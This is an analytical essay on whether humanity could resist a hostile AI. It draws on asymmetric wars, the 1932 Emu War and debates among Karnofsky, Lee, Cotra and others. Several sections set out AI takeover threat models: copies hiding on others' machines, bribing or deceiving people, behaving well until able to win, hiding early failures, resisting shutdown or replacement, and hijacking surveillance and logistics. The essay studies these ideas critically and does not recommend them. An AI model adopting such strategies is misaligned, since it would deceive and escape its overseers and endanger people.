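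Iran is only loosely comparable to the Iraqi insurgents and the Taliban, who hid among civilians and fought soldiers trying to control their countries. Iran is a state with ministries, factories and air defences that an enemy can find and bomb, and its government needs oil revenue. The United States has not tried to occupy Iran, so its soldiers do not need to work out which villagers are fighters.

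The bombing of North Vietnam is a much closer match, because its success also depended on a decision by the enemy's government. The United States can destroy Iranian missile sites, but it cannot make the strait fully safe unless Iran stops attacking or loses every means of doing so. The United States is now trying to restore the free passage that ships had before the war.

But North Vietnam's allies replaced what it lost, while Iran's main source of income is disappearing. The blockade, an old method of war, may do more to make Iran compromise than 13,000 strikes did. Feffer was right that the bombing would not bring a quick victory, but his claim in April that Iran had effectively blocked the strait is no longer true.

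### Drones on the weaker side

Ukraine is the best example of a weaker side using new technology well. Feffer points out that Russia has more money, soldiers, artillery and drones, but that Ukraine has been better at producing new kinds of drones. Some intercept Russian drones and missiles, which saves scarce Patriot missiles, and others hit targets deep inside Russia.

Cost is a large part of the appeal. Outside estimates put an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone, which Russia uses in large numbers, at around $35,000. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million:

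$4,000,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 114

A defender who fires a Patriot missile at every Shahed drone spends more than a hundred times as much as the attacker. Cheap interceptor drones can make defence cost less than attack, which is why Ukraine's matter so much. In June 2025 Ukraine also smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at several air bases, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around 10 of them.

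AI has spread in the same way. Some Ukrainian drones carry software that keeps them on course for a target after Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The software runs on a small, cheap computer, so a country does not need a huge data centre to use it, though somebody has to train it first.

Groups much weaker than Ukraine also use drones. On 7 October 2023, Hamas dropped explosives from small drones onto the cameras and remote-controlled guns along Israel's border barrier, which had cost over $1 billion. From late 2023, the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used drones and missiles to drive much of the shipping out of the Red Sea, and American bombing did not destroy their ability to attack.

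But drones do not always favour the weak. In 2020, drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia, which was poorer. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in Mosul, Iraq, in 2016 and 2017, but still lost the city. Russia copied many of Ukraine's methods and could produce drones on a larger scale. A weak side gains most when it adopts a technology first, or when it only needs to do damage while its enemy has to protect everything.

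### From finding targets to winning

Finding targets faster increases the number of strikes only until an army runs short of something else, such as aircraft, missiles or people to approve attacks:

strikes per day = the smaller of (targets found per day) and (targets the army can hit per day)

Suppose an army finds 50 targets a day and could hit 400. If AI raises the number it finds to 500, the army hits 400, eight times as many as before. If AI then finds 5,000 a day, the army still hits 400. It may choose better targets, but it needs more aircraft and weapons to hit more.

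Political results do not increase in step with the number of strikes. Hitting an air defence site makes the next raid safer, but killing a leader may either cause the government to collapse or bring in a successor who is just as determined. Killing Khamenei was a major success for American and Israeli intelligence, but nine months later the Islamic Republic was still in power and setting conditions.

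Lindsay predicted something like this in November 2025, three months before the war, arguing that AI makes killing easier but that war remains "a costly bargaining process" in which people decide what they want and how much they will suffer for it. Iran's refusal to compromise fits this argument well, but it applies less to a war in which the stronger side has nothing to bargain for and simply wants to destroy its enemy.

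### Limited evidence about an AI acting for itself

In both wars, people decided whether to fight, what to demand and when to stop. No published account suggests that an AI chose the American strategy towards Iran or Israel's plans for governing Gaza. If those plans were bad, the American and Israeli governments were at fault, and we learn little about how well a superintelligence would plan a war.

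Some evidence suggests that AI could help with planning too. Feffer cites a US Air Force exercise in January 2026 in which an AI system worked over 100 times faster than people. It produced tactically workable plans 97 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for the human planners. But a workable plan for an air raid won't necessarily make a hostile government give in.

The armies also supplied the pilots, ships, missiles and bases that the AI lacked, and officers could reject Maven's suggestions. The Pentagon could also replace the model. Anthropic refused to remove its contract's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. An AI acting for itself would not have to follow such orders, but it would need its own forces or people willing to fight for it.

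The evidence about surveillance applies more directly to a contest between AI and humanity. Israel followed Khamenei's guards through Iran's own cameras, and it tracked more than a million phones in Gaza without recruiting their owners as informants. An AI that could enter such systems might learn a great deal about its opponents before they knew they were in a conflict. It would still have trouble tracking people who stayed underground and sent messages by hand, as many Hamas commanders did.

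## What does the Emu War show?

In every war described so far, both sides were human and neither was much cleverer than the other. Sceptics of AI takeover sometimes cite the Emu War, in which one side was plainly much cleverer. In late 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were eating wheat in Western Australia. The soldiers withdrew about five weeks later, with most of the birds still alive. Newspapers called the campaign a war as a joke, and the name stuck.

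### What happened in 1932

After the First World War, Australia settled thousands of former soldiers on farms, some on poor land at the edge of the wheat belt. Wheat prices collapsed in the Depression, and a promised subsidy never came. Then about 20,000 emus arrived from the dry interior on their yearly migration. They ate and trampled the crops and left gaps in the fences that let in rabbits. The law had protected emus until 1922, when officials reclassified them as vermin, according to Scientific American's *The Great Emu War*.

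The farmers had seen what machine guns could do and asked to borrow some. Sir George Pearce, the Minister of Defence, agreed, provided that soldiers fired the guns and the farmers paid for the ammunition. The force was Major G. P. W. Meredith, a sergeant and a gunner, with two Lewis guns (light machine guns) and 10,000 rounds, enough to kill half of the emus if every round killed one.

On 2 November the soldiers found about 50 emus near Campion, out of range. Local farmers tried to drive them towards the guns, but the birds split into small groups and ran. Two days later the soldiers hid near a dam as more than 1,000 emus walked towards them. They held their fire until the birds were very close, but a gun jammed after about a dozen kills and the rest scattered. Meredith then mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck could not catch the birds and bounced so badly that the gunner never fired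 a shot.

MeatEater's *The Great Emu War of 1932* quotes a letter in which Meredith defended himself. He wrote that an emu could run at 45 miles an hour (other accounts put the top speed nearer 30), so after the first burst of fire the target was "only visible for a very short time". He also said the birds faced machine guns "with the invulnerability of tanks".

By 8 November the soldiers had used 2,500 rounds. Estimates of the birds killed by then range from 50 to 500. Pearce withdrew the guns. The next day, *Win for Emus* (1932) in the Auckland Star reported that one member of parliament had called the operation "this farce" and another had said the emus were winning every round. But the farmers kept asking for help, and Meredith returned on 13 November. This time he did better. The operation killed about 40 emus in the first two days and around 100 a week by early December. He left on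 10 December.

### Doubts about the figures

Meredith reported 986 kills with 9,860 rounds, exactly ten rounds a bird, and said that exactly 2,500 more emus had died of their wounds. The historian Murray Johnson, who wrote the main scholarly account, the 2006 article "Feathered foes", objected that nobody could have known how many birds were wounded (quoted in Popular Science, *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won*).

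The number of kills also looks high. Suppose the first attempt killed 300 emus, as one official report had it, and the second killed 100 a week for four weeks:

300 + (4 × 100) = 700

Even 986 kills would be about 5 per cent of the 20,000 emus. Johnson thought the guns had probably made the crop losses worse, because the birds trampled ripening wheat each time they scattered. But in 1935 a local newspaper, the *Coolgardie Miner*, credited the guns with saving what was left of the harvest.

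Killing emus may not have been the government's main purpose. Johnson suggested that the government wanted to be seen helping struggling veterans, and Western Australia would soon vote to leave the federation. A newsreel cameraman went along, and in January 1933 British cinemas could show British Movietone News' *Western Australia Makes War on Emus* (1933), which showed dead emus lying in the wheat.

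### The "Argument From Emus"

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk Cegłowski gave in Zagreb. It replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book of the same name warned that machines might become far more intelligent than us and destroy us.

Cegłowski gives two examples about cats before he turns to the emus. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could not have put an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Cegłowski argues that an AI on a server would have the same trouble, because it would have to talk people into doing things for it. Albert Einstein could have used his hands, but then his hands would have helped him, not his intelligence, and the cat might still have got away. The emu example extends the argument to groups of people who use "all their wiles and technology" and still fail against less intelligent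 animals.

In Cegłowski's version, Australia sent troops in pickup trucks with machine guns on the back. He says the emus took up guerrilla tactics and won a war "from which Australia has never recovered".

This is a good joke, but the argument depends on Australia having made a serious effort. It sent three men with one armed truck, which was useless, to save the wheat in one district. There is also no sign that the emus had tactics. They ran away from loud noises. One of the soldiers claimed that each mob had a tall leader that kept watch while the others fed, but a bird can keep watch and raise an alarm without having a plan. The guerrilla joke is much older than the talk. The ornithologist Dominic Serventy had written that "the Emu command had evidently ordered guerrilla tactics".

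The emus also lacked the human guerrilla's best protection, which is being hard to tell apart from civilians. The soldiers could identify the birds on sight and did not need them to provide informants or obey a new government. The emus survived because they were fast, tough and numerous and had an enormous area to run to, while the army had two guns.

Still, the Emu War shows that intelligence only helps if its owner has some way of acting on it. Meredith learned quickly. Within about a week he had tried an ambush at close range, moved south to where the birds were said to be tamer, and put a gun on wheels, but each idea failed because of a jammed gun, rough ground or the speed of the birds. Running away works against many plans, including ones the fleeing animal could never understand. An AI could likewise know what it needed to do and lack the equipment to do it. This is a fair objection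 to treating intelligence and power as the same thing, though it leaves open how long the more intelligent side would go on lacking the means.

### The second encounter

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, answered the talk in 2017 with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI replied to the cat example that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier, and to the emu example that "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party". People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. For mosquitoes, scientists have developed a gene that makes males father only sons, who inherit it and do the same, until too few females are left to keep the population going.

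What happened to the emus after 1932 mostly supports MIRI. Farmers asked for the army again in 1934, 1943 and 1948, and the government refused each time. It kept paying bounties for dead emus instead, and hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934, almost three times the number of birds that had caused the original trouble. The killing went on for decades, and Trench Art's *Australia Once Lost a War With the Mighty Emu* cites a newspaper estimate of almost 300,000 emus killed between 1945 and 1960.

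| Method | Period | Emus killed | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three soldiers with machine guns | November–December 1932 | 986 (claimed) | About 200 |
| Bounties | Six months of 1934 | 57,034 | About 2,200 |
| Farmers and other hunters | 1945–1960 | Almost 300,000 (estimate) | About 400 |

The bounties dated from 1923 and had seemed to make little difference before the war. They worked in 1934 because they put many people with rifles into the same country as the birds, so the hunters were as dispersed as the emus. Intelligence played a part in this, though a sceptic could credit the result to numbers and money, because people are the only animals that can get thousands of strangers to work towards one aim by offering to pay them. An AI with money could do the same.

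MIRI's principle is weaker when the less intelligent side can also learn. The emus ran from guns in 1945 just as they had in 1932, but the North Vietnamese worked out what the American sensors detected and found ways to fool them. People facing an AI would also study its methods, though perhaps too slowly.

The principle also depends on there being a second encounter. Australia risked only embarrassment in 1932, so it could fail and try something else. If an AI tried to seize power and failed, people might shut it down, or at least watch its successors much more closely. But it might get several attempts if it hid its early failures or they looked like ordinary accidents.

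Rats and mosquitoes are also awkward examples for MIRI, because humans haven't wiped out either. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so lack of interest doesn't fully explain their survival. They survive partly because people worry about side effects, as MIRI notes about a disease engineered to kill rats, and partly because small animals that breed quickly are very hard to eliminate.

### The emus that did not survive

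People wiped out the emus on Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island in the nineteenth century. The emus on the two smaller islands died out first. British colonists who arrived on Tasmania in 1803 and 1804 found emus plentiful there. By 1838 the naturalist John Gould thought it would take a month's search in the remotest parts of the island to see one. The Tasmanian emu was probably extinct by about 1850, though some records give 1865.

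Colonists hunted these birds mostly for food, not as part of a war. They brought dogs, which Tasmania had not had before and which could run down an emu that a man with a gun would have missed. Colonists also burned and fenced the land where the emus fed and bred, and rats may have eaten the eggs. Historians cannot say how much each of these mattered. Some colonists noticed the decline and objected. In 1832 a Hobart newspaper compared the emu to the dodo and urged the government to save it.

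So people exterminated Tasmania's emus without particularly trying to, but failed to get rid of emus where they sent the army. The Tasmanian case is closer to what many people fear from AI, because the colonists had nothing against emus. Cegłowski's talk makes fun of a thought experiment in which a machine with nothing against people kills everyone because it was built to make paper clips and human blood contains useful iron.

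### Unable or not interested?

Australia has more than 600,000 emus today, partly because mainland emus, unlike those on islands, could retreat into a dry interior that hardly anyone wanted to farm. Post-war killing took roughly 20,000 birds a year, about 3 per cent of today's population, and emus lay large clutches of eggs. Exterminating them would have taken a far bigger effort, kept up for years in country with few roads.

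Nobody wanted that. The farmers wanted to harvest their wheat, and a fence could protect it without killing any birds. According to Popular Science, the state eventually spent £52,000 on 135 miles of fencing around its wheat-growing areas. Later extensions brought the fence to nearly 850 miles. It restricts the emus' movements well, but it has harmed other native animals. The law now protects emus again.

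Three men with two guns were unable to clear the emus from Campion. But mainland emus as a whole seem to have survived more because Australia had little interest in wiping them out than because it couldn't, much as powerful states give up small wars they could continue. We can't be sure, because Australia never tried to exterminate them, and people sometimes fail to get rid of an animal even when they badly want to, as with mosquitoes. Emus are large and easy to see, though, and settlers with dogs and simple guns wiped out all of Tasmania's within about fifty years.

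The Emu War offers little comfort about AI. The emus survived an opponent that wanted only to keep them out of the wheat, and an AI might want more from us than that. They also did not win in any sense that would matter to people, because they have no control over their own future. Humans decided to protect emus, then to treat them as vermin, then to protect them again, and humans decide where the fence runs. We would likewise have no control over our future after an AI takeover.

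### The emus and Iran

On 17 July 2026 the Reuters columnist Clyde Russell argued in *Trump's Iran lesson from Australia's emus* that the Emu War and the American war with Iran both show that superior firepower can fail against an enemy "built to survive" (Russell, 2026). According to a Bengali summary, Naya Diganta's *ইরান দমনে ব্যর্থ ট্রাম্প*, he reasoned that American strikes could do great damage without defeating Iran, because it had scattered its command posts and weapons as the emus had scattered their flocks. Iran only had to last until the economic cost became more than President Trump would bear. Fences had dealt with the emus after the machine guns failed, and Russell recommended containment for Iran too.

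The comparison is loose, because an emu behind a fence can do no harm, while Iran can still attack ships from inside its borders. But the blockade of Iranian ports is a kind of fence, so the advice has held up fairly well.

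## Would humanity have the advantages that insurgents had?

People fighting a hostile AI would have some of the advantages that the Viet Cong and the Taliban had, including home ground and a strong reason to fight. They would probably lack the most important one, an enemy that could lose patience and go home. But for now they have an advantage that few insurgents had, because AI systems cannot keep running for long without human workers.

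The conditions that help a weaker side win would apply to humanity only if an AI were the stronger side, and no AI is today. Much of the disagreement is about whether one could become stronger than humanity.

### Could an AI become the stronger side?

Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes starts from an AI that can do whatever a person working from a computer can do, and no more. Developing such a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever built the first one could immediately run a great many copies:

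copies that can run for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky uses a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate that if the system arrives around 2036, there would be several hundred million copies of it. That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. He asks readers to imagine an equally large population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them, even though they would have no bodies on Earth.

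The journalist Timothy B. Lee did not accept that the copies could then build up enough military equipment to overpower everyone else. In a comment under an article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, he supposed that an AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. He argued that it would need a large factory to make killer robots. Such a factory requires a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Employees would work out what they were making, and some would report it. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but Lee thinks a global war also requires heavy equipment.

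Karnofsky's essay, which came first, contains some answers. The copies could bribe, blackmail or deceive people into owning the land and signing the forms, so officials would see an ordinary company. They might also take over their owner's servers while appearing to do their normal work. They might develop a biological weapon, which needs far less industry than an army does. Or, if governments had already put AI in charge of drones and aircraft, they might not need to build an army.

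Lee largely accepts this last danger and proposes that people keep control of weapons and key infrastructure. One reader replied that this would mean giving up a lot of productivity. Lee's objection is strong if an AI tries to build an army in secret, but it doesn't help much if the AI gains control of existing armies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further than Karnofsky. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as chess programs defeat the best human players. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that most tasks are not like chess. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that a fast enough computer beats chess players because they are limited by how much they can calculate, whereas medical researchers are limited by what nobody knows yet, and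 faster thinking can't replace a clinical trial.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They doubt that the idea of superintelligence, as people usually define it, makes sense.

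War resembles chess in some ways and medicine in others. Searching software for a security flaw is mostly a matter of trying many things quickly, but predicting how a town will react to an occupier requires knowledge that may not exist until someone occupies it. Lee argued in another Understanding AI discussion that a million AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people could design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader replied that engineers can build skyscrapers without first watching prototypes fail because they already have good data and models. An AI could still run some tests, the reader added, as long as it needed few enough to stay ahead of people. This holds for familiar kinds of weapons, but new kinds would probably need more testing.

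Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks less likely to hold than it did, because by late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about level with professional teams. They were not far ahead, however, and nobody knows how much better a forecaster could get.

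The two sides disagree most about what people will choose to do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI affects the world only when people deploy it, so people have many chances to limit what it can reach. Karnofsky expects companies to put AI into every part of the economy because it is profitable. On his view, AI would get the workers, infrastructure and resources that Lee says it needs, and would not have to fight for them.

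### How much does AI still need people?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could do without human labour. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, calls AI self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing even after every human died. It would have to mine raw materials, make chips, run power stations and repair all the machines involved. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how the number falls.

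Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent, expects it to take about fifty, and thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

The main disagreement is over robots. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them. Lee thinks their bodies also fall short, because they lack the human hand's sense of touch and break down too often. A robot can't replace someone who works for thirty years if its elbow motor wears out after a week. Lee is cautious partly because, six years earlier, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has since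 grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere.

Suppose manufacturers made 10,000 useful robots this year and doubled their output every year. After ten years they would be making

10,000 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10 million robots a year

and would have made about 20 million altogether. That is roughly as many as the people AI now depends on, so Cotra's ten years is not absurd. But if each robot lasted only a year, just the latest 10 million would still be working. The doubling also can't begin until robots are worth buying.

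Training a robot to use its hands may take a lot of practice. A calculation on the blog Steel for Fuel, in *On linemen, robots, hands, and brains*, starts from the fact that language models need trillions of words of training, while a child hears about 150 million on the way to adulthood. If the model's total is 1.5 trillion, it needs 10,000 times as much as the child. A person has lived for about 184,000 hours by the age of 21, and the blog counts all of them, even those spent asleep, as practice in using the hands. At the same ratio, a robot would need

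184,000 × 10,000 ≈ 1.8 billion hours

Robots could pool what they learn, so a fleet of 100,000 practising day and night would accumulate 1.8 billion hours of practice in about two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds that an AI able to do most office work remotely would already have to be good at learning skills that are hard to put into words.

Chipmaking also depends on that kind of skill. The most advanced chips come mainly from the Taiwanese company TSMC, where thousands of workers know the quirks of particular machines. Lee imagines everyone in the chip industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, because TSMC cannot keep up with demand. A capable enough AI might also relearn it by trial and error.

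Electricity is another constraint on AI. The largest data centres use about as much power as a large power station produces, and people maintain the stations, the lines and the data centres. Machines already do most of the work in many industries, but Lee points out that the last 1 per cent of the work often needs a person on site, so a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. He therefore doubts Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough to support a large AI population whose robots did the rest.

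An AI that killed or drove away its human workers in 2026 would soon begin to break down. As long as this is true, humanity meets two of the conditions for a weak side's victory: the AI cannot remove the population, and it needs something from people that it cannot simply seize. If the AI becomes self-sufficient, both conditions may cease to hold. It could then kill people or drive them off their land, as the colonists in Victoria did to the Gunditjmara.

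Human workers could also go on strike, but strikes can fail. When the FLN called a general strike in Algiers in January 1957, French paratroopers broke it within days by tearing open shops and forcing people to go to work. Shutting down the power grid and computer networks would hurt people as well as AI, because people depend on them for food, water and medicine.

An AI would not need everyone's cooperation. Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI could in theory run a society in which people wore cameras and followed instructions through earpieces. He hopes people would not tolerate it. Cotra worries about the number of workers needed falling, because if an AI needed only a few thousand, they could all be people it had forced or won over.

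Dependence on people would not necessarily stop a patient AI either. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well while people make them more numerous and more powerful, and to act only when they have a real chance of winning. An AI that expected its makers to replace it soon would have less reason to wait.

### Resolve and time

Unlike the powerful states that gave up small wars, an AI might be fighting for survival. If people were trying to shut it down everywhere, it would have nowhere to withdraw to, so its position would be more like the Soviet Union's in 1941 than America's in Vietnam.

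An AI would also not answer to voters or soldiers' families. *Liberty by Design* points out that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, and that companies, governments and armies all fail if enough people leave them. French conscripts helped to defeat the coup of 1961 by refusing to support it, but an automated army would have no conscripts, whether a human dictator or an AI commanded it.

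The AI's losses would also be different, because destroying a computer does not destroy the AI running on it if there is a backup somewhere else. But the AI could not simply copy chips, electricity or factories, so people could still do real damage by attacking data centres and power lines. An AI with a limited aim, especially one it could achieve by trade, might then stop fighting, but an AI that expected people to delete it if it lost would have little reason to stop.

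People would probably fight hard if they believed that losing meant death, but they might not believe it. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit people by telling them that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better. One reader in the first Understanding AI discussion quoted the novelist Neal Asher, who imagined machines taking power so gradually, and keeping people so comfortable, that hardly anyone wanted a revolution. Another reader expected political opponents to unite as soon as they learned of a hostile AI. Past wars give some support to both views, since invasions have often united people, but many people have also accepted a conqueror who left their daily lives alone.

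A long war usually helps guerrillas, but it might not help people fighting an AI. While the AI still needed human workers, its machines would wear out and time would favour people. Once it could build its own robots and power stations, it would grow stronger every month. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes work by Damon Binder on a basic solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build. Binder found that the system could double in size within weeks. If each doubling took eight weeks, in a year it would grow by a factor of

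2^(52 ÷ 8) ≈ 90

No economy has that much robot labour today, and shortages of materials or land might slow the growth. But if growth close to this rate is possible, the AI would multiply while people tried to outlast it.

### Home ground and hiding

At the start of a conflict, people would hold nearly all the land, factories, power stations and weapons, a far better position than the Viet Cong had. But the AI could behave like a guerrilla on its home ground, computer networks. Karnofsky suggests that copies of it could spread across many sites and run secretly on other people's machines. People would then face the identification problem themselves. Switching off every suspect computer would also stop hospitals, banks and water systems, much as shelling a village to kill a few guerrillas also kills their neighbours.

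An AI would have fewer places to hide than a guerrilla, though. A large model needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so the most capable copies would have to run in a limited number of buildings, which governments could watch if they chose to.

Some of the buildings might be in a country that protected them. Karnofsky thinks AIs could make a deal with a government, or collect enough weapons that others would hesitate to attack, as many small countries do now. The AIs would then have a sanctuary, as the Taliban had in Pakistan.

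Networks also give an AI some influence over the physical world. One of Lee's readers pointed out that warehouse workers already pack goods according to a computer's instructions, and that drivers follow the routes on their phones. An AI that took over those systems could send goods and vehicles where it chose, without recruiting anyone. Someone, apparently Lee, replied by asking how traffic jams and swarms of toy drones would lead to control of the world. They might not lead to that, but disrupting an enemy's supplies has long been useful in war.

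Hiding would be harder for people than it was for the Viet Cong. An AI that tracked people through phones and cameras, as human armies did in Gaza and Iran, could follow most of the world's population at once. Small groups might still hide underground as Hamas's fighters did, but eight billion people could not, and those who hid would find it hard to organise or get food. Hiding among civilians would not help against an AI willing to kill everybody in an area.

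### Allies and divisions

Humanity as a whole would have no foreign power to send it weapons or shelter its fighters. Its only possible outside allies would be other AI systems.

Lee expects many competing AIs rather than one that rules the world, and one of his readers adds that people would direct many of them. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs would not protect people if the AIs had goals different from ours and were willing to work together. He thinks the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans.

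AIs might not work together. A reader in the first discussion doubted that even one AI would always agree with itself, since people and companies often don't. Copies of the same model might cooperate better than human strangers because they could predict one another well, but this would depend on what they wanted. Two copies that want the same outcome in the world have no reason to fight, but if each wants to survive, they might compete for the same computers.

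AI allies would also be hard to trust. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, argues that people have good reason to avoid relying on AI systems whose values they cannot check. This caution would slow a hostile AI's rise, because people would hesitate to give it important jobs, but in a conflict it would also make them hesitate to accept help from a friendly AI.

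Tools that do not pursue goals of their own could help people without raising this problem to the same degree. Grace argues that we should compare an advanced AI with people who have the latest AI tools, not with unaided people. An AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than a human artist using the image generators of late 2022. The same could be true of defending computer networks, as long as people's tools kept up.

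People would be divided, and an AI could look for allies among them, as Cortés did in Mexico. A commenter in the second Understanding AI discussion, apparently Lee again, doubts that an AI would be good at this, because people are easiest to persuade face to face, by someone they trust. An AI would start with no friends and no way to meet people in person.

That comment dates from the time of GPT-4 and is now out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical about superhuman persuasion, wrote in 2025 that the spread of AI companions had surprised most observers. Some AIs therefore do start with friends now. An AI with money could also hire people.

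The table applies the conditions for a weak side's victory to humanity, before and after AI can do without human labour.

| Condition | While AI needs human workers | Once it does not |
|---|---|---|
| More resolve than the enemy | Doubtful, if both sides are fighting to survive | Doubtful |
| Belief that resisting is better than surrendering | Depends on what people know and what the AI offers | The same |
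| Somewhere to hide | For small groups | For small groups, if the AI cares whom it kills |
| Supporters who supply food, information and recruits | Yes, though people would be divided | Yes, but under heavier surveillance |
| Ability to keep imposing costs | Strong, through strikes and power cuts | Weaker, mainly through sabotage |
| People on the enemy's side who can stop the war | Only the workers and soldiers it relies on | None |
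| An enemy that cannot remove the population | Mostly | No |
| An enemy that needs cooperation | Yes | Probably not |
| Outside help | Only from other AIs | Only from other AIs |

### The size of the gap

The wars behind these conditions were all fought between people of about equal innate intelligence, so the FLN's leaders, for example, could understand anything the French army did. People might not understand what a superintelligence was doing until it had finished.

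Grace doubts that greater intelligence must win. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and the most intelligent people do not run the world. A genius born in the Stone Age might have invented a better rope. Modern people are powerful because they inherit the work of millions of others and can buy a share of what their society produces. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them, about 100,000 people on the Manhattan Project took several years to build the first atomic bombs. By this reasoning, an AI somewhat cleverer than any human should not be able to outdo a whole society.

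This is a good argument against a lone AI that is only a little cleverer than we are, but it is much weaker against Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, which would themselves be a society. Grace accepts that many AIs together could be more capable than a large number of people, and guesses that AIs will be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating. One reader of Patel's essay on intelligence and power similarly argued that, whatever decides which individual becomes powerful, the communities that think best together generally get their way if they have the physical means.

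It is also unclear how much a superintelligence could work out from limited information. A reader in a third Understanding AI discussion quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. The reader considered this a typical exaggeration of what pure intelligence can do. Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be one of the hypotheses it was considering. A commander with the right hypothesis would still have to find out whether it was true, which in war may mean sending someone to look.

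Chess shows how much a gap in skill can matter when both sides have the same pieces. Chess ratings predict the share of points that the stronger player will win:

share of points = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))

Under the Elo formula, a gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91 per cent. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, which gives the better one more than 99.99 per cent. If war were like this, Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that the contest would not be close. But the formula applies to games in which both players start with equal forces, and in a war today people would start with almost all of the forces.

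## What would an AI and its human opponents each have to achieve?

France and the United States lost in Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan while trying to keep in place governments that many people there opposed. An AI might not need to do that. It could try to rule people, but it could also try to kill everyone, to seize what it needs and ignore everybody else, or to gain control without fighting. The lost wars are much better evidence about ruling people than about the other three aims.

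In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales points out that if AI systems could seize vast power, people would not necessarily lose theirs, because that depends on what the AI does with the power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists three possibilities from Bales's work. AI systems could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder for them to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. Only domination looks much like a military occupation. An AI could disenfranchise people, for example, while leaving them comfortable and never giving them an order.

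### Ruling people

An AI that still depended on miners, electricians and chip engineers would need them to keep working. Sullivan's research suggests that strong states struggle to achieve aims that depend on the other side's cooperation. Skilled workers can also do their jobs badly on purpose. Some of the prisoners whom Nazi Germany forced to build V-2 rockets sabotaged them, although the guards hanged people they suspected. Workers in a chip factory would have even more opportunities for sabotage, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

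But many conquerors have ruled unwilling people for years. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about extinction from AI, gives the example of the Netherlands in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). By its figures, the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million then surrendered:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

This makes conquest look too easy, because Germany had already invaded with a large army, and more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in five days of fighting. The years that followed are better evidence. Most Dutch officials stayed in their jobs, and their careful population records helped the Germans find and deport the country's Jews, about three quarters of whom the Nazis murdered. Workers in and around Amsterdam went on strike against the persecution in February 1941, but the Germans broke the strike within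 days. The occupation lasted until Allied armies defeated Germany.

So an occupier can control an orderly, well-documented country for years if the officials carry on working. An AI that took over a rich modern state would find payrolls, tax records and cameras already in place, and many people would keep going to work because they needed the wages. It would still need robots or obedient armed people to do what the German soldiers did. If it had them in every country, there would be no outside army to end the occupation, as the Allies did.

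### Killing everyone

In May 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A collapse of civilisation that left any survivors did not count as extinction.

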